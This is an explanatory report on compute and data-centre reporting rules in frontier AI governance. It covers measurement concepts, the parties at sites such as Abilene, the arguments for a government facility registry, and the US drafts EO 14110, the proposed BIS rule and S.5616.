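# Compute and data-centre reporting in the governance of frontier AI

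## What compute is and what a facility report can contain

Compute reporting rules require the owners or operators of large data centres, or the companies that rent out computing power, to tell a government what machines they have and, in some versions, what those machines do. The European Union has required reports from all but small data centres since 2024, for energy policy reasons. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told companies to report large AI computing clusters, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on technical ways of checking compliance with compute rules, credits the order with showing that governments can administer such reporting, which is generous given that the order lasted less than fifteen months. Nobody had tested how accurate or complete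 the reports would be if companies had reason to cheat.

Regulators take an interest in compute because AI development depends on it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and compute as three technical inputs. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute comes from physical machines that are housed in buildings, draw electricity and can be counted.

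### Chips, clusters and two ways of counting

"Compute" here means computing power used for AI. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first made for drawing images). Google mostly uses chips it designs itself, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium.

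AI companies use these chips mainly for training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, which is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but popular products give so many answers that, according to Sastry and colleagues, inference uses most AI compute overall. The balance varies by company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly equally between research and development and inference, with a larger research share the year before. The same site can do both kinds of work, so a count of its chips does not show which it is doing.

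A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers use clusters of many AI chips, with networking fast enough for them to work on one task. The networking matters as much as the number of chips, because the chips must constantly exchange results during training and a slow connection leaves them idle. A data centre does not always correspond to one cluster. Epoch AI warns that the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster, since a company may split one site among several tasks. A company may also link several sites into one cluster, but this is uncommon so far, and companies have demonstrated it only below the largest scale.

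The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind chips perform on numbers with a decimal point. From this unit come two measures that are easy to confuse. Capacity is the rate at which a chip or cluster can work, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Use is the total amount of work, in FLOP. The pair corresponds to megawatts and megawatt-hours in electricity, and two formulas connect them:

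capacity = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

use = capacity × utilisation × time

For a site with several types of chip, the first formula applies to each type and the results are added. "Peak" is the manufacturer's figure for the chip, and it depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. A chip performs more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so a capacity figure is ambiguous unless it states the precision. Epoch AI measures capacity at 8-bit precision and converts it into "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip whose peak at that precision is 1,979 trillion operations per second.

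Utilisation is the share of peak capacity that a task achieves. It always falls short of 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 50 per cent utilisation, a cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s performs about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. The formula includes only the time when the task is running, so it excludes time when chips are broken, held in reserve or not yet in service. An inspector could therefore, in principle, establish capacity by counting chips and looking up their specifications, but calculating use requires knowing what the chips did over weeks or months.

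### Who knows what

Many data centres involve up to five kinds of party, so the owner may not be able to answer every question about the site. One company owns the building, and another may operate it, looking after power, cooling and security. An infrastructure provider (also called a cloud provider) owns the chips and rents them to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The end customer uses the developer's product. At some sites, one company could answer every question. Meta, for example, owns the chips in its Prometheus data centre and uses them itself.

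A site in Abilene, Texas, has all of these and also a landlord, Lancium, which provides the land on a ground lease as well as the power infrastructure, according to Bisnow, a property news outlet. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital and with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure to finance the buildings (Crusoe, 2025). Crusoe designed and built the site and operates it. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI estimates that the site had reached about 1.02 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, or 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second at 8-bit precision.

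Each company sees a different part of this. Crusoe can read the electricity meters and knows when a hall is full, but has no need to know what the chips are computing. Oracle knows how many chips it installed and what it bills for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) finds that infrastructure providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. According to the paper, this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from inference and to estimate how much compute the run used. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to establish what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. OpenAI has that information. Its end customers know what they ask of the product, but normally don't know which building the answer comes from.

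Public statements about a data centre do not always identify who owns its chips or who uses it. When Crusoe (2024) announced financing for the first two Abilene buildings, it described the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale" company. Epoch AI notes that satellite and aerial pictures may also leave both the chip owner and the user of a site unclear.

European law already deals with this division of knowledge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) distinguishes "enterprise" data centres, where one company runs everything for its own needs, from "colocation" sites, where customers install and manage their own servers, and "co-hosting" sites, where the operator also supplies the servers. Abilene would look most like colocation, with Oracle as Crusoe's customer. The operator must report in every case, which is awkward for a colocation operator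 because the servers belong to someone else. The regulation therefore allows a colocation operator to collect figures from its customers through an anonymous internal system. In the first two reporting periods, if it lacked full data on server and storage capacity, it could also give figures for part of the site, with an estimate of the percentage of computer-room floor area they covered.

Conversely, a law that placed the duty on "infrastructure providers" would not cover Meta's own use of Prometheus if it defined them as companies with outside customers. Heim and colleagues therefore count companies that supply compute only to themselves as providers.

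### What a report could ask for

A facility report is a statement to a regulator about a data centre. A registry is the regulator's up-to-date collection of these reports. A report's possible fields range from facts any neighbour could observe to some of a developer's most closely guarded secrets. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Field | Typical content | Who usually has the information |
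|---|---|---|
| Location and owner | Address, owner, operator, opening date | Building's owner or operator |
| Power supply | Electrical capacity, yearly consumption, sources, cooling water | Operator |
| Number and type of chips | Count of each model of AI chip, networking | Infrastructure provider or other chip owner |
| Customers | Who rents the chips, and how many | Infrastructure provider |
| Share of compute by purpose | Split between research, serving users and other work | Frontier developer |
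| Records of single training runs | Chips, hours, code and data for each job | Frontier developer |

Reporting laws can skip some of these levels of detail. Executive Order 14110 covered a cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but none of the levels between location and computing power. The European regulation requires detailed reporting on electricity, water and waste heat, as well as server capacity, measured by a standard efficiency test for ordinary servers. It has no field for AI chips or for what the servers do. An official with the full European file on a site could work out how efficiently it is cooled, but not whether it could train a leading model.

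Honest power figures for the same data centre can differ, depending on what they measure. Crusoe called Abilene a 1.2-gigawatt data centre, while Epoch AI puts its IT power, the demand of the computing equipment alone, at 824 megawatts. Both can be right, because Epoch AI finds that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to IT power. It also finds that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. A form that asks for "power" without specifying which kind will therefore collect figures that can't be compared. Power still has the most political momentum of any reporting field in the United States, where a bill by Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would make the larger AI data centres report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center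 Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

The customer field adds commercial relationships to a report. Know-your-customer rules, which banks have long followed, require sellers to identify their customers and keep records about them. Executive Order 14110 sought to apply such rules to infrastructure providers' foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues proposed extending them to domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site serves SpaceXAI itself, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic, which competes with SpaceXAI. A single entry for "user" could not list all three, and a company might well object to telling a regulator how much compute it rents from a rival.

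Breaking compute down by purpose requires someone to decide what each job was for. California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December 2026. The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). It measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose the method. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they object in *Analyzing SB 27* that a developer could pick the method and the assignment of chips that make its research share look smallest.

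Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe both this field and the one below it in the table most concretely. They propose that a company log every job with its owner, type of chip, time window and GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). One sample entry is a research job that took 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and it names the training program and the dataset. The company would then sort the jobs by purpose and add them up. In their invented example, 64 per cent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. Another 2 per cent falls between these two categories because it serves customers but feeds back into training. Safeguards against misuse take 4 per cent, research with little effect on capabilities takes another 4, and 7 per cent sits idle. The company would publish only the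 totals, with some explanation of method, and would keep the log itself but open it to an outside auditor.

A list of reporting fields does not show who can see the information. Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them, and would often have infrastructure providers keep information and disclose it only when a law or warrant requires it. The European regulation requires operators to report, but each site's figures stay confidential to the Commission and the member state concerned, and only national and EU-wide totals are published. A customer list kept in a provider's files may therefore be less intrusive than a chip count on a public website.

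### Facilities and models

Much AI reporting is about models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to assess catastrophic risks, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Brookings explains that developers must publish the transparency report, which summarises what a frontier model can do, before they release or modify the model. A facility report describes a site, so it can be written before any model has been trained there and remains current when one model replaces another, but it does not show whether a model is dangerous.

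Executive Order 14110 required companies to report both the capacity of their clusters, in operations per second, and the computation used in training runs, in total operations. The second formula above links the two measures. A site of known capacity can perform only so much computation in a month, which limits how much any model trained there could have used. The link is much weaker when several developers share one site or one developer uses several.

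Somebody would still have to check the answers in a facility report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the existing regimes it reviews rely on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them. For uses that occupy thousands of chips for months, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an inspector must both confirm that declared uses are what the company says they are and rule out undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

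Supporters of a government list of large facilities consider it a cheap first step. Others want reports mainly to benefit power grids and nearby communities. A third group thinks reporting matters only if it is tied to enforceable limits on AI development, and opponents think it is costly and measures the wrong quantity. They disagree about how much can be learned from a report, whether anyone would notice a missing facility, and whether a company's account of what its chips were doing can be checked.

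## The case for a government list of large AI computing facilities

Supporters of a government list think officials should find out who has the machines to build advanced AI before deciding how to regulate it. Belfield pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that governments used to learn about a leading model only after its developer announced it, unless the developer chose to tell them earlier.

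The current form of this view comes from two papers published in early 2024. Sastry and colleagues explained why governments should monitor compute rather than other inputs to AI, and Heim and colleagues proposed that infrastructure providers do much of the monitoring. Lennart Heim, a lead author of both papers, had already proposed know-your-customer rules for these providers with Janet Egan in 2023. Neither paper is an unqualified call for a registry. The 19 people who wrote the first, several of them at OpenAI, disagreed about which of its policy ideas were desirable, and Heim and colleagues say theirs is not a blueprint ready for use.

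### Why watch compute

The argument starts with developers' heavy dependence on compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. They kept buying because larger training runs reliably produced better models, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws". Anyone who wants to build a leading model therefore has to assemble a very large cluster first.

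Large AI clusters are hard to hide, a property Sastry and colleagues call detectability. One that Amazon announced, with 20,000 H100 chips, needed more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Epoch AI's figure for the computing equipment at Abilene is more than thirty times that. A site of this kind also needs permits, a grid connection and a budget in the billions. Only about 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 megawatts in 2023, so a list of the largest would have been short. Sastry and colleagues admit that a determined owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

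They also list three other properties of compute. It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job is unavailable for another. A published algorithm has neither feature, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Excludability matters more for acting on a list than for making one. Compute is also quantifiable, whereas nobody has a good way to measure the talent of a research team. The third property is that very few companies make the hardware. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. A regulator could therefore compare what owners declare with what the few suppliers sold.

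Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. Data, algorithms and talent get no "high" ratings, and a finished model gets one, because few companies can produce it. These ratings are the group's judgements rather than measurements. The rating for quantifiability is too high if it covers how compute is used as well as capacity. As they concede, finding a data centre is not enough to identify the models inside it.

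Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate AI products once they are on sale, as they do in most industries, but think those rules would come too late for the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy once somebody had stolen the model or posted it online. A model could also do great damage without being widely used, since one that could design a dangerous pathogen would need to do so only once. Some risks could arise inside the company before any release. Regulators therefore need information about development as well, and compute is the most practical input for them to track.

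This reasoning supports more than a list, because it calls for regulators to know about training runs, and a list of sites shows only who could carry one out. Sastry and colleagues accept that the location and ownership of chips "can only tell a regulator so much", because most AI development takes place on rented machines. To learn more, a regulator would have to ask the company that rents them out.

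### Providers between developer and regulator

Large clusters are expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale, so many developers rent. Heim and colleagues say this helps a regulator because each infrastructure provider serves several AI companies, which leaves an agency with fewer firms to deal with, and because the provider can identify the few customers whose usage is large enough to matter. Governments already use private companies in this way. Banks must act against money laundering, and airlines verify passengers' identities and must sometimes deny them boarding. There are far fewer providers capable of supporting frontier AI than there are banks.

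The first of the four roles the proposal gives providers is *securer*. Providers protect the buildings, hardware and networks that hold a developer's model, including its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. Heim and colleagues think existing protection, if the customer also takes care, is enough to stop opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state. Belfield was more pessimistic, writing in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders.

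As *record keepers*, providers keep track of who their customers are and how much computing each one used, without making judgements about them. These records would let officials follow changes in AI development, connect an account to a legal entity, and trace responsibility after an accident. As *verifiers*, providers also check what customers have declared. If a developer says it trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider compares this with its own data and flags any mismatch. Before giving a developer enough chips for a very large run, the provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government.

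As *enforcers*, providers withhold computing power from customers who break the rules. They already suspend accounts, but blocking a single model is much harder because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it.

Reporting to the government is a separate duty, and Heim and colleagues would use it sparingly. They accept that regulators may want providers to report large training runs without being asked. For other matters, they suggest anonymised totals, or a report only when the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government could then hold little more than the list of clusters and notices of the largest runs, while each customer's history stayed with the provider.

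Providers learn some things about their customers through ordinary business, without opening the customers' files. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of a sample of large and small providers. The table gives their findings.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
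| Billing | Number and type of chips rented, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably with slower work |
| Single machine | How busy its chips and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably with slower work |
| The task itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

Billing data is the most reliable. It gives an upper limit on the computation a customer could have performed, and the customer can't easily falsify it because the provider controls the machines. Cluster data suggests what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay evenly busy and exchange data in regular patterns, with little outside traffic, while a cluster that serves users communicates constantly with the internet. Regulators would still need audits to verify the provider's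 records.

A customer might split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees a run large enough to report. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the reporting threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips to take part. This is convincing for a model ten times over the threshold, but a developer could still split a model slightly over it between two providers.

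The larger difficulty is that some leading developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues bring these developers under the rules by counting them as providers, but a company that checks its own declarations has no reason to find fault with them. Close partners have a similar problem, and the paper's examples from 2024 are OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. It suggests whistleblower schemes, direct inspections, operating licences for providers and antitrust action, but doesn't work out any of them in detail. Dean and Larsen later gave a fuller answer with their log of every job, which an outside auditor could open.

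There is no independent intermediary for Meta at Prometheus or SpaceXAI at Colossus 2, so the regulator has to rely on information from the company it wants to check. This is less of a problem for a list of sites than for a record of how they are used, because outsiders can at least confirm that a building exists and draws power.

### What the list would be for

Supporters mention several uses for such a list, which require different amounts of information. The use most relevant to frontier AI is early warning. Belfield describes notification of large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign cloud jobs as a way to prevent a run that is both undetected and unauthorised. A list of sites would identify the companies with enough capacity to attempt one. It would also help officials forecast what AI may soon be able to do, when combined with scaling laws and growth trends. Sastry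 and colleagues compare such forecasts to the climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The regulator would still need information about customers or use to know that a run had started.

Even a basic list of large AI computing facilities would help the government protect them, since an agency would struggle to decide which sites to protect first without knowing where they are and who runs them. The US Commerce Department said the reporting rules it proposed in September 2024 were meant to ensure that advanced AI was safe and could withstand cyberattacks (Shepardson, Reuters, *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*). Concern has since spread from theft to interruption. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats uninterrupted compute as a national security priority because federal agencies increasingly run important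 functions on AI, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may target data centres to harm a rival. However, a central list would itself attract spies. Sastry and colleagues raise this danger for reports on compute use, and add that officials who move to a competing company would take sensitive knowledge with them.

A list could also help enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to rival countries, but smugglers can divert chips after a lawful sale. Belfield would have inspectors confirm that the chips at a site match its usage reports, which would also show whether any were missing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments deny licences to exporters whose entries in a chip registry look suspicious. A foreign company on a sanctions list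 could also rent chips it is not allowed to buy, so Heim and colleagues want providers to know their customers. Officials would need chip counts, and preferably an identity number for each chip, because a site's address and total capacity would not be enough for any of these measures.

Governments could also use the information for planning. Totals by type of user would show how much less computing power universities and small companies use than the largest firms, and so where public money for computing might help. Usage data would help governments compare the environmental impact of AI with its benefits.

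Emergency response can mean shutting down a model that is causing harm or dealing with a power shortage. If officials can trace a harmful model to a host, Sastry and colleagues suggest, they could work with the provider to shut it down, as authorities do with servers that host illegal websites. On power shortages, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* reports that before Winter Storm Fern the Energy Secretary wrote to grid operators about using backup generators at data centres and other industrial sites as a last resort against blackouts, and that several operators requested and received orders to do so. An official in that position would benefit from knowing which sites have generators and whom to call, although this was not an argument for an AI registry.

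An inexpensive list of addresses, owners and contacts would therefore be most useful for purposes that have little to do with frontier models in particular. To serve the purposes that made AI researchers interested in compute, the list would need to include the more intrusive fields.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

Most writers who have since taken up the idea want either more than a list or a list of something else. Belfield, a lead author of the Sastry paper, wrote his proposal in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. He would start with notification of large data centres, then add anonymised usage reports to auditors, and then inspections. Companies that refused would be barred from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. He thinks this is manageable because it concerns only five to ten very large companies. He says an end to the gains from scale, much better algorithms, or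 training spread over many distant sites would undermine the plan.

Inference now matters more to the argument because developers can improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests having cloud providers track unusually large spending on inference, though it says this would probably work less well than watching training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the companies renting out training clusters also handle inference, so the same customer checks and records could in principle apply to both. It also cites the objection that capable open-weight models weaken the whole approach, because anyone can download them and run them without going through a few large clouds. The shift towards inference affects a facility list less than a rule about training runs, since a site's capacity is the same whichever work it does.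 However, a list would not help with small deployments outside the listed sites.

Others question whether the data centre is the right thing to list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule for every site above about 5 megawatts and objects that it would cover hundreds or thousands of them. Most would have no AI chips, since a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate attributed more than 80 per cent of data-centre power use to other work, and some would house classified government networks. The paper would track the chips instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would start with chip manufacturers, who would report production and sales to an international body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines the two approaches. Owners of clusters above a threshold would declare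 them to their own government, and supply-chain records would help to show whether the declarations were complete. These declarations would support a treaty that limits AI development, a much broader aim than knowing which facilities exist. The objection about irrelevant sites is sound against a threshold in megawatts, but a threshold in AI chips would avoid most of it. Sastry and colleagues had already recommended leaving out small-scale and non-AI computing.

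Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, also favours starting with a simple fact, and asks companies to publish how much compute they used to train each model. Companies already have this figure and could release it without waiting for a law, but it would not reveal where the chips are.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, extend the provider roles abroad. A government may claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate, so Washington could ask an American cloud company about a data centre in another country. To estimate this reach, they collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent by investment value and 56 per cent by value among those described as having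 AI uses. A company might still not answer, because the host country may claim authority over the same site. The estimate is also rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator from public sources for 53 per cent of the projects, representing 36 per cent of the value. This gap is an argument for requiring owners to name the operator.

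## How American drafts would build a registry of AI computing facilities

For about a year, Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government where their large computing clusters were. No federal rule written for AI requires this now. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 and a Senate bill from that December, S.5616, would have made the requirement permanent. All three texts use the same capacity figure, 10²⁰ operations per second, but they define a cluster differently and require companies to report different facts about it.

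### The 2023 order and the first survey

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health, had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023).

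The Secretary could decide which clusters counted, but the order supplied an interim definition. The machines had to be in a single data centre and "transitively" connected by links of over 100 Gbit/s (billion bits per second), so two machines belonged to the same cluster if such links joined them through a third. Together, they had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Abilene has about twenty times this capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. The interim threshold for a model was 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequence data such as DNA.

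The order set no penalty or confidentiality rule of its own for these reports. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls, uses to survey industries that matter to national defence. The regulations require companies to answer these surveys even if a private non-disclosure agreement forbids it. If a company doesn't answer, the Bureau can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a court to enforce it. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that builds data centres, but the prison term might worry an executive.

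The same regulations make every answer confidential, and the Bureau may disclose one only if its Under Secretary decides that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. The Bureau may also inspect a company's records and premises, and for a list of data centres that power could matter more than the fine.

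The Bureau sent its first survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. A White House fact sheet announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report their safety test results and "large computing clusters able to train these systems". According to the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau surveyed companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. A company that only rented out its large cluster might therefore not have received the survey, although the order covered such companies. The gap was probably small, since the biggest cloud companies also train models, and the law firm WSGR reports that some compute providers answered.

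The survey could only reach companies the Bureau already knew about. It could have told officials more about those companies' clusters, but it was a poor way to find clusters owned by anyone else. The Bureau later called the survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many clusters were listed.

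### The rule proposed in September 2024

The proposed rule would have replaced the questionnaire with a standing duty to write to the Bureau every quarter. The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, any individual in the country, and any entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches. Coverage therefore depended on who held the cluster rather than where it was. An American company would have had to report a cluster that its branch ran in Norway, but a foreign company that owned one in Texas directly, rather than through an American subsidiary, apparently would not have.

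Either of two "applicable activities" triggered a notice. One was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with networking above 300 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The draft dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid the duty by dividing a cluster between neighbouring buildings if the links between them were fast enough. But it also raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, so it no longer covered clusters with links between those speeds.

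The Bureau also tried to settle how companies should count operations. The rule counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, even though chips often do both in one step. It excluded the higher peak figures that manufacturers quote for "sparsity", which a chip reaches only when it can skip numbers that are zero. However, the rule did not specify a numerical precision. An H100 has twice the peak capacity at 8 bits as at 16, so some clusters would have exceeded the threshold only if measured at 8 bits.

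Notices would have been due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering the past quarter and anything planned for the next six months. A company expecting to take over a new cluster in September, for example, would have had to include it in its April notice, which covered plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to send a corrected version, and this could happen repeatedly. The company would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification, unless the Bureau granted an extension.

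After filing a notice, a company with no applicable activities had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. Once it had made seven such confirmations in a row, it could stop filing until it had something new to report. For at least 21 months, a regulator could therefore tell a company with no new clusters from one that had forgotten to file.

This schedule would have made the rule better at recording events than at keeping a registry up to date. The order applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster, but reporting under the rule began when someone came into possession of one. An owner whose cluster did not change could therefore have stopped filing after seven quarters while the cluster kept running. In one passage of its explanation of the rule, however, the Bureau says it expects companies to report for as long as they meet the requirements. To know which clusters existed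 on a given day, officials would have had to combine old notices, survey answers and reports of later changes, and rely on those records being complete.

The most surprising part of the rule is the list of questions. The Bureau had to ask about four topics:

- work on training dual-use foundation models, and the security of that work;
- ownership and protection of model weights;
- results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them;
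- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities that raise national security concerns.

None of the four topics covers the location or capacity of a cluster. The Bureau repeated the order's requirements on both when it introduced the rule, and it could ask about other topics. WSGR expected questions about the clusters a company owned or planned to buy and about its computing capacity for developing models, partly because of what the January survey had covered. But the binding text guaranteed much more information about models than about the buildings and chips that had triggered the report. A company that owned a cluster but developed no models would have had little to report on most of the four topics.

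The Bureau's legal authority helps explain this emphasis. Surveys under the Defense Production Act assess whether industry can meet the country's defence needs, so the Bureau argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would depend on AI models and needed them to be reliable and secure. It said less about why the government should know where the clusters were.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. As clusters grew, more companies would have exceeded the thresholds unless the Bureau raised them.

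Enforcement would have rested on the existing survey regulations, which fit the new duty badly. Their penalty clause is written for companies that fail to answer a request from the Bureau. The draft added no penalty for a company that never sent its first notice, even though this failure would keep its facility off the list. The government might still have prosecuted under the Act itself. The survey regulations also let the Bureau exempt a company less than a year old, and developers often set up a new company to own a data centre. The Bureau could refuse the exemption, but it would first have had to find out why the company was new.

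The Bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. On that day, in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a submission for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked it to add a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware, and a confidential channel through which employees of AI companies could report information important to national defence. The registry would have given officials something to compare the companies' notices with, which the draft lacked.

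President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the U.S. Code on CustomsMobile. The Bureau never adopted the proposed rule, which cited the order as part of its authority, but does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. The rule would have become section 702.7 of the federal regulations on commerce, but part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition.

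The older survey regulations remain, so a future administration could use them to send a questionnaire to owners of large data centres without a new law, as long as the Defense Production Act is in force. It would have to show that the questions served the Act's purposes and that the government did not already have adequate data.

### A Senate bill with two fields

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), a U.S. Senate bill, comes closest to creating a plain list of facilities. Mitt Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024 with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. Owners of a "covered data center" would have to report it to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The report would have two required fields, the facility's location and its owner's name.

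The order also required reporting of each cluster's total computing power. Under the bill, officials would know only that a site had reached 10²⁰ operations per second, so they could not tell a site that barely qualified from one twenty times larger. They also would not learn who operated it, what chips it held or who rented them. But an owner would find it hard to argue that an address and a name were a burden or a trade secret.

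The definition of a covered data centre describes machines in one place with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, "including" those with networking of over 100 Gbit/s for training frontier models. The word "including" suggests that fast networking is an example and not a condition, so sites without it may also be covered. The table applies the three definitions to some invented sites.

| Invented site | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule | S.5616 |
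|---|---|---|---|
| One building, 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, 400 Gbit/s links | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same building with 200 Gbit/s links | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The same building with 10 Gbit/s links | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Two sites 50 km apart, each with 0.8 × 10²⁰, joined by 400 Gbit/s links | Not covered | Possibly covered | Not covered |

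The building with slow links would be of little use for training a leading model, but it could serve many users. Whether it belongs on the list depends on whether the government wants to know about training capacity or about AI computing in general. The bill settles this question, perhaps unintentionally. Omitting the two distant sites is more serious if developers learn to train across them at the largest scale.

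The bill also leaves unclear who counts as the "owner". It defines a data centre as a set of machines, which at Abilene would make Oracle the owner. But it requires a report on any "facility" a person owns, and that word might better fit the buildings, which a joint venture financed. A careful regulator would ask both companies for a report. OpenAI, which uses the chips, would not appear in the report under either reading.

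The bill leaves timing to later regulations. The new office would have a year to set up reporting procedures, and the Secretary of Commerce could add deadlines. No clause requires an owner to report a planned site, or to update the report after enlarging a site. The capacity threshold is fixed. Every two years the Secretary would recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, but the bill provides no such review for data centres, so more sites would qualify as chips improved.

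The bill would require the office to write procedures to protect proprietary or sensitive information. It does not provide for the strict secrecy of the Defense Production Act, but it does not require the office to publish the list either.

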